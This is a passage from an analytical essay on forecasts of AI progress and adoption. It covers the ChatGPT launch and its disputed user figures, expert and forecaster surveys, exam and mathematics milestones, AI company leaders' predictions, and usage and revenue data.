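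Altman told Stratechery that he had worried about releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together, because the combination would have felt to many people like a machine passing the Turing test. He wanted to introduce the interface first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said he had mainly wanted to get the computer systems working before GPT-4 arrived.

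Several of these reasons may be true at once. Roose's account is closer to the event but relies on anonymous sources, while Altman and Brockman were speaking years later, when they had some incentive to make the launch sound carefully planned. They agree that many colleagues were doubtful. On the OpenAI podcast (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, recalled that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

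### What the staff expected

Brockman told Forbes early in 2023, "None of us were that enamored by it," and added that nobody had thought ChatGPT was really useful. OpenAI called it a "low-key research preview" and, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, told employees not to describe the release as a product launch. Altman's public announcement was more hopeful. He wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", but gave no date or number, and called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations.

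Some employees made numerical forecasts. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic's account of a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI had prepared enough servers for about that many. The Verge describes a poll on the company's internal Slack in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone suggested a million, and colleagues called this wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe separate contests or different memories of the same one.

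A million people signed up within five days. The highest bet in the pool was too low by a factor of at least ten, and the typical guess in the poll was too low by a factor of 20 to 100.

The low guesses had some basis. The company had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that spring and attracted almost no interest. BlenderBot 3 had flopped, and Galactica had just failed. Fedus told Heaven that, after so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot, he knew the odds were against them.

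OpenAI had also tested ChatGPT on people outside the company. Brockman recalled about 200 testers, and said that OpenAI had to pay them to use it. The Verge reports that the team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, of whom Fedus thought around 10%, or about five people, used it every day. But two of the testers, both company founders, kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this as a sign of lasting appeal, and Fedus said that the private test had given them some confidence that people might enjoy ChatGPT. Until the release, though, OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT would attract a huge number of people or just had a few fans.

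### The launch

On launch night, users in Japan overloaded the servers while most of the team was asleep. Nick Turley, who ran the product, said on the OpenAI podcast that on the first day he thought the dashboard that counted users was broken. On the second day he thought ChatGPT might be a local craze in Japan, and on the third that it was going viral but would soon fade. By the fourth day he believed it would change the world.

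OpenAI was not ready to run a popular service. It ran out of graphics chips and database connections, and its login system could not handle the traffic. During outages, visitors saw an error page with a short poem about the failure. According to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), the company moved some of the traffic to the supercomputer it used for training, which delayed work on later models. Altman told Stratechery that using GPT-3.5 had been a lucky choice, because a better model would have attracted even more people.

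The product was also unfinished. It did not save past conversations. The team had expected people to want this feature, and it was the first one users asked for. Turley said some staff had wanted two more weeks to train a better model.

### Where "100 million users" came from

The best-known statistic about ChatGPT, repeated by Sarma and colleagues among many others, is that it reached 100 million users in two months. The figure comes from the bank UBS, not OpenAI. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), UBS used traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb and estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023 and about 13 million unique visitors on an average day. Fortune (2023) and other outlets reported that this made it the fastest-growing consumer app in history. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App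 of All Time, UBS Says* (2023), also citing UBS research, gives a figure of 123 million.

Other estimates at the time were much lower. Two people familiar with the company's figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Forbes estimated more than five million users. Willison (2023) thought the 30 million figure was more reliable than UBS's, because UBS relied on Similarweb, which estimates traffic partly from data that browser extensions collect.

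The daily figures support Willison. Every visitor makes at least one visit, so there should never be more visitors than visits. Yet UBS's estimate of daily visitors is 2.6 times the number of visits Roose's sources gave. If the monthly estimate was too high by the same factor, the true figure for January would be about 38 million, reasonably close to the 30 million the insiders reported.

This is only a rough check, because the two sets of figures may cover slightly different dates and define a user differently. Even 30 million users in two months would be much faster growth than Instagram's, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million. But a forecast that uses ChatGPT as a precedent for how fast people will take up the next product could start out about three times too high if it is based on 100 million.

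### Google's response

Within weeks of the launch, Google declared a "code red" and began speeding up work on many of its AI products. At a staff meeting in December, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because of the "reputational risk". On 6 February 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The public could join a waiting list from 21 March.

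Google's earlier caution had some basis. An early advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT made mistakes constantly, but they did OpenAI no comparable harm. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a single false answer had become a serious problem for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be accurate.

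Google had kept its chatbots from the public since 2020, but announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. It could hardly have built the technology from scratch in that time, so the long delay must have been largely a choice. But many reviewers found Bard weaker than ChatGPT. Google may have had a model that could converse well but done less than OpenAI to make it helpful.

### Which explanations have evidence

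Leike told Heaven that OpenAI did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral. Others have offered several explanations that account for different parts of the surprise.

The popularity of ChatGPT must have depended partly on its ability to follow instructions. This explanation has the best experimental support, since Ouyang and colleagues measured how strongly people preferred models trained to do so. That ability was probably necessary, but it was not enough, because developers had been able to buy access to InstructGPT for ten months and it had not become widely known.

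OpenAI's earlier models lacked a free and simple interface. Comparing them with ChatGPT is close to a natural experiment, because the benchmark scores hardly changed while the number of users rose enormously. But OpenAI changed the price, the interface and the conversational training together, so no one can say how much each contributed. BlenderBot 3 was also free and easy to use but did not become popular, which suggests that a good interface could not make up for a dull chatbot. Publicity also helped ChatGPT. In the days after the launch, Schulman's Twitter feed filled with screenshots of people's conversations, which advertised it for free and showed new users what to type.

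OpenAI's staff had also grown used to a better model. Altman, Brockman, Chen, Agarwal and Roose's anonymous sources have all said some version of this. Brockman said that whenever the company has a new model, its employees can see only the flaws in the old one. By November they had been using GPT-4 for about three months, so GPT-3.5 looked poor to them, while most of the public had never used anything like it.

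Plenty of testimony supports this explanation, but nearly all of it was given after ChatGPT had succeeded. The explanation also doesn't account for most outside testers, who had no access to GPT-4 but still seem to have been lukewarm. The failure of earlier chatbots, including those of 2016, probably lowered expectations too. Even an employee who had never seen GPT-4 could have bet on fewer than 100,000 users after looking at BlenderBot.

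Large companies had not already given the public a chatbot partly because they feared for their reputations. Google cited safety and bias in its statements about Meena and LaMDA, and Dean connected this caution to the company's reputation. Google may also have had a commercial motive, since it earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them. Companies are less likely to mention such a motive in public, so the lack of statements about it is weak evidence that it did not matter.

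Rivalry explains when ChatGPT was released, but not why so many people wanted a chatbot. Without it, OpenAI might have waited for GPT-4, and the public would probably have got its first widely used chatbot a few months later.

### What insiders knew and what they got wrong

OpenAI's employees were not surprised by what ChatGPT could do, because they had trained the model, tested it for months and sold similar models to developers. They also knew that GPT-4 was better. Brockman said that after first using GPT-4, the company had no doubt that the model would change the world over the coming years. The employees' forecasts of AI capabilities were far better informed than those of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey that summer.

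Forecasting the product was harder, even for OpenAI's own staff. An employee who knew the company's plans in October 2022 would probably have expected a public chatbot running GPT-4 in early 2023. That would have been wrong by only a few months, but the executives had changed their minds about the chatbot at least twice that autumn. Outsiders could not have known about GPT-4 or these reversals. At best, they could have noticed that several companies had the technology and that one of them might release it at any time.

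The adoption forecasts were much worse, and knowing the technology well did not help. Brockman has said his own "prediction error" was failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5. He had expected great demand to come with the next model. Altman thought ChatGPT would do well, but not as well as it did, and he still underestimated demand after people had been using it for several weeks. Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalls Altman telling staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

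## Forecasts of AI ability made after ChatGPT, and how they scored

AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and seven months after GPT-4's. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people, who together gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 2022 survey's date was 2060, when recalculated with slightly improved software. The date thus moved 13 years earlier in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months", after changing by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

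A change in who answered probably doesn't explain this. The organisers contacted authors from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The shift also appears under the less optimistic of the two wordings, which asked respondents for probabilities. Those respondents put human-level AI 34 years away, sooner than the combined estimate of 37 years from the two groups of 2022 respondents.

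Most researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues also said that progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so their second half began around the spring of 2021.

Dates for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 milestones that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. A few moved much further. The expected wait for a bestselling novel by AI fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030, and the date for automating the work of AI researchers moved 25 years earlier.

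A distant date should move by more years than a near one, but that explains only part of the difference. The expected wait for human-level AI shrank by more than a third. If the wait for a milestone that seemed ten years away in 2022 had shrunk in the same proportion, its date would have moved from 2032 to about 2029. Researchers had apparently changed their minds more about the far future than about the next few years, although their near-term forecasts had been the most visibly wrong.

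The early end of the forecast for human-level AI was also fairly stable. The combined forecast from 2022 gave a 10% chance by 2029, and the one from 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027. Researchers had mainly become less confident that it would take a very long time.

### An exam bet and a biology challenge

Two well-known people set AI an exam in this period and underestimated how soon it would do well.

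Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics and graded its answers a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, that AI would not master such exams by 30 January 2029. Under the terms Caplan posted, he would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its work as he would a student's. The AI would have one attempt at each exam, and Barnett would win if it got an A− or better on at least five of the six.

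Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row. He thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him more like "mass hysteria" than a sensible reaction.

Three months later, after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reader gave it the same exam. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett had also graded GPT-4's answers, and reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he gave it an A despite trying to imitate Caplan's nitpicking.

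Caplan first thought the model had seen his blog post about the exam during training. Friends told him it had not, but he wanted a better test. He had just written an exam for a new course, so no earlier version existed. GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class, as he describes in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

The bet covers six exams, so two results do not settle it. But Caplan had thought an A unlikely within six years, and it took three months. His 95% figure was about whether technologies live up to their promises, which depends on products and their effects as much as on ability, while the bet was only about ability. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so a system that could get an A on his exam probably already existed when Caplan made his bet about 2029.

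Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was much better informed, as he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, he recalled challenging the company in mid-2022 to build an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without being specifically trained for its questions. American high-school students take the exam for college credit. Gates chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years.

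OpenAI was ready by September. Gates watched its model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and write answers to six open-ended questions. An outside expert gave the model a 5, the top grade.

Both men had based their forecasts mainly on the models they had seen, when a much better one was already finished or nearly so. The two stories are famous because the forecasts failed so quickly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

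### Famous problems in mathematics

The worst forecasts in the later surveys were about mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. They expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, longer than for any other task in the survey. By comparison, they expected writing a high-quality machine-learning paper to take 19 years and wiring a new house to take 17.

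AI Impacts surveyed the field again a year later. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results, which it did not publish until 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate in December 2024 for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. So the date had not come any closer in a year of rapid progress, and may have moved a few years further away, though the two figures may summarise the answers differently.

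In September 2026, 21 months after that survey, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Researchers had expected a wait of about thirty years. According to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The survey's definition of "feasible" cannot excuse the forecast, because a task becomes feasible no later than the first public success.

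Other groups expected these results sooner, but still too late. Metaculus (2024) opened a question on when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and about a one-in-four chance before 2030. On the LEAP panel in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance of a solution by 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to figures cited by Sarma and colleagues. The panel's median therefore does not reflect a large minority whose forecast now looks reasonable.

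Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, and now calls this "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. He may still score well. If his estimate was for the panel's own question, the September proof came too late to count because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, and his penalty would be about 0.005.

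Some of the best forecasts came from people in the industry. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis suggested it would take a year and a half, which was nearly right, although another company reached the goal before Google DeepMind. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance in mathematics in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

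### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did far better at predicting a single year of progress on a set of benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the best scores AI would reach by the end of December. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI.

AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter, and they were not typical of AI researchers. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. A few were experienced forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

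| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
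| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI's o3 model set new records around the time the survey opened. The organisers updated the questions a few weeks later, after some people had already answered using the lower scores.

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 20 points too low for Cybench, about 13 points too low for OSWorld, and 7 points too high for SWE-Bench Verified. The first version of Epoch AI's analysis gave the OSWorld score as 66.3%, but a later result raised it.

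Predicting no change would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld. On FrontierMath, it would have missed by 17, even starting from o3's score. But on SWE-Bench Verified, it would have missed by 9, only slightly worse than the forecasters' 7-point error.

Some respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, several seem to have underestimated the models because they judged the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate the trend in scores. Others wrongly thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected scores to rise quickly because many companies trained their models to do well on it. Epoch AI found this reasonable and could not fully explain why the result was lower than forecast. Between them, models had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved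 that many.

The RE-Bench result is less certain than its close match with the forecast suggests. A score of 0 on that benchmark means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 means matching a human expert. The result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Two other leading models were not tested and might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average possible, so they can't have looked closely at the question.

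Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about when AI will replace human workers, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two forecasters whose dates for advanced AI differ mainly for this reason. One year of benchmark results therefore does little to show which of them is right.

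The survey also had questions about dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates its own models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Did it rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
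| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score of the three resolved medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Most of the penalty came from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help to someone with only basic training, which they had thought unlikely. The score is weak evidence because it rests on only three questions, all graded by the company that made the models. It does suggest that the same people found abilities harder to forecast without a numerical trend to extend. They also badly underestimated revenue.

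### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to follow a fixed panel of experts over several years, with a new set of questions each month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. Because the organisers can ask the same people a question again, a change in LEAP's forecasts is more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change in ESPAI's, where almost all the respondents are new each time.

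In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their ratings by no more than one point, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

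The panel's FrontierMath forecasts were much too low. Todd, who joined in August 2025, predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which he says was higher than most members' forecasts. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast.

The AI Digest respondents, forecasting months earlier, had expected 40% by the end of 2025. The typical LEAP member expected less than that even by the end of 2026. Part of the difference may come from the starting point. The 24% in the AI Digest table was OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the version released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. Someone starting from 10% would naturally give a lower forecast. Who was in each group must matter too, since AI Digest's readers were unusually confident of rapid progress.

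The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming contests. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast almost five years early, scoring 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

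The size of that miss is uncertain because the benchmark has few problems and they change every quarter. A reader who commented on the institute's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15. The forecast was too low by either measure, but Todd's figure may come from a different set of problems, so the two scores should not be treated as points on one trend.

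Another LEAP question was about the 80% time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes (3.1 hours) for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

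A simple trend would have produced the same answer, so the forecasts were not careless. In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but roughly every four months more recently. A forecast depended mostly on which of these rates the forecaster used. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly the experts' median. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. Todd predicted about 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and thinks that is on track.

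| Question for the panel | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of an even chance of an 8-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts here, the reverse of the XPT result. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was also slightly earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050, whereas in the XPT their date for advanced AI was 14 years later. Although the definitions of AGI and advanced AI differ, and the two groups are close on most LEAP questions, superforecasters can no longer be described simply as the more sceptical group.

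Scoring questions like these early makes the forecasts look too pessimistic. Because a record can only rise, we can already know in September that a forecast for December was too low, but we can't know that one was too high until the year ends. The same bias affected the 2023 gradings of the 2016 survey. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are far too large for the remaining weeks of 2026 to change, but a fair average for the panel requires results from all the questions due at the end of the year.

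### Todd's scorecard and AI 2027

In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if current trends continued. Critics at the time accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks about three of his projections are on track and three or four underestimated progress.

His scorecard also covers five of his numerical forecasts for LEAP, including two on how much people would use and pay for AI. By his count, three results were within his ranges and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far above them. If these were the panel's usual ranges, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss about half the time, so two misses out of five are no sign of overconfidence. The misses are more worrying because both were large and in the same direction.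 Todd attributes them partly to compromising between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and partly to misreading how percentages grow.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He bases this mainly on benchmarks and revenue, which grew especially fast. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

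Todd includes *AI 2027* among the most accurate long forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research and building superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Many readers thought this timeline was far too fast. In a 2026 update, the group estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

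At that pace, an event that the scenario places ten months after publication would happen after 11 to 14 months, and its December 2027 events would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the scenario depends on AI greatly accelerating AI research in 2027, and progress before then is weak evidence of whether it will. The estimate of the pace also comes from the scenario's own writers.

The scenario was meant as its writers' single most likely story, not as a set of median dates, and Todd notes that such a story tends to be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for some event, with a 25% chance, but that delays could push it back by one to thirty years. The median might then be 2031. If the event comes in 2029, someone who read the story as a median forecast will think it failed, but the forecaster might consider 2029 slightly early.

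By April 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to replace an AI company's human programmers in 2028, according to Lee's (2026) *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to grade AGI predictions. The scenario had superhuman AI programmers arriving in March 2027.

### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions, and several have failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

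AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks all three as missed. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The fifth, also marked as missed, was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

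The success rate of one in five is probably lower than the rate for a random selection of predictions would be, because the site is meant to record "the loudest public predictions about AI". The one correct prediction was of an Olympiad result that both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT had thought very unlikely.

The verdicts are open to argument. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the figure was already true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. It was certainly false by his deadline for all the software written in the world, which is probably closer to what most listeners took him to mean. Altman's prediction was about adoption as well as ability, and he said only that it "may" happen. Companies sold many programming agents in 2025, but few businesses saw their output change much. Musk's claim is the clearest failure, since no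 AI at the end of 2025 could do everything that a capable person can.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that powerful AI, by which he meant AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Nobody can score this forecast because he gave no probability. His wording is consistent with either a 5% or a 60% chance by 2026, and readers who remember only the year will make the forecast sound more confident than it was.

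Todd rates company leaders' predictions more favorably than the ledger does. He thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that anyone who had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The two assessments are compatible because they treat delays differently. If a leader says that something will happen in six months and it takes twelve, the prediction is a complete failure in the ledger, but only a small delay to Todd. The ledger's score should matter to someone deciding whether to sign a contract this quarter, but someone planning for the next five years would have been better served by the leader's prediction than by one that put the event in 2040.

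Todd's rule multiplies the stated time by a number between one and three. Tripling the upper end of Amodei's three to six months gives a latest date of September 2026. But the rule comes from short forecasts over one unusually fast period, and Todd doesn't show how many claims he checked, so it should not be applied to much longer forecasts. Musk's prediction gave AI about 20 months. Tripling that would move the deadline to 2029, and nobody yet knows whether the prediction will come true by then.

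AI company leaders may have done well on short-term forecasts partly because they were describing systems they already had. A company testing its next model can base a six-month prediction largely on what that model already does and when it plans to release it.

Since 2018, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital has ended his annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and he publishes his own grades for them. Lee reports that Benaich judged two of the ten predictions from 2025 to be right, five partly right and three wrong. When a prediction had several conditions, he graded it on all of them, not just the easiest. This is stricter than most people are with themselves, but half the predictions were graded "partly right", a category that leaves much to his judgment.

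The last of Benaich's nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is simply "AGI 2027". Lee objects that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so no one will know how to score the prediction in a year's time. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as the date for a commercial system that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 23-year gap may reflect a deep disagreement about AI, or Benaich may have a much lower standard for AGI.

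## Forecasts of users, revenue and everyday use

Before ChatGPT, people forecasting chatbot use could draw only on niche products and failures. From 2023 they also had a popular chatbot, whose user numbers OpenAI regularly announced, and expectations about user numbers became much more accurate. Revenue forecasts mostly stayed too low, sometimes by a factor of two, until OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn of 2026.

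### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI usually reports weekly active users, meaning people who use ChatGPT at least once in a given week. This is stricter than the monthly measure behind the disputed figure of 100 million for January 2023. Sam Altman announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and the company has reported higher figures since.

| Date of OpenAI's statement | Weekly users |
|---|---|
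| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |

The number of weekly ChatGPT users doubled in nine months, then in six, then in eight. ChatGPT gained about 50 million weekly users a month between December 2024 and October 2025, but less than half as many a month over the following winter.

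The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that OpenAI missed its internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Judging by the February figure, it probably fell short by 10 to 20%. A target isn't quite a forecast, since managers often set targets they only hope to reach. Still, this overestimate was a much smaller error than the staff's guesses in 2022, which were too low by a factor of ten or more.

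*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and two universities, reports that users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 26 per user. Over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, compared with about half of messages a year earlier. A forecast of ChatGPT's popularity based on its value to employers would have missed most of this use.

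Outsiders had trouble estimating even the current number of paying customers. In June 2024 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that 7.7 million people subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan. Three months later a leaked email from an OpenAI executive put the number above 10 million. *OpenAI's Financials*, by FutureSearch, counts the estimate as a success, given how fast the service was growing. But FutureSearch had estimated 2.1 million users on the two main business plans, while the email gave one million for all the higher-priced plans. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), about nine times the total in the email.

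### Comparison with the PC and the internet

Surveys can measure how widely people use generative AI across all companies' products. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, used a national online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Respondents read an explanation of generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT, and then said whether they used it for their job or outside it. Anyone who said yes counted as a user, however rarely they used it.

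By late 2024 nearly 40% used generative AI. Among workers, 23% had used it for work in the previous week and 9% used it every workday. The economists compared this with government surveys on earlier technologies, measuring each technology's adoption from what they considered its first mass-market product. They published an update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

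| Technology | Starting point | Users after two years | Users after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | No survey | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 20% | 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 40% | 55% |

A forecaster who had used the PC or the internet as a precedent would therefore have expected only a third to a half as many users by 2025 as there actually were. The PC was a good precedent for use at work, however. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and a similar share used generative AI at work two years after ChatGPT's release.

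The comparison depends on the starting dates. Hobbyists were buying home computers in 1977, and some people were paying for writing tools built on GPT-3 in 2021, so choosing other dates would change the gaps. Also, the cheapest IBM PC cost over $1,500 in 1981, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with a phone or computer. Faster adoption is therefore weak evidence that people found generative AI more valuable than the PC. It does suggest that forecasters should expect a free service to spread faster than one that requires expensive equipment.

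### What annualised revenue measures

Most revenue forecasts are about annualised revenue, which Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, define as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Some companies instead annualise the revenue of a quarter or even a single day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI adds its subscription income to customers' projected use of its other services, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

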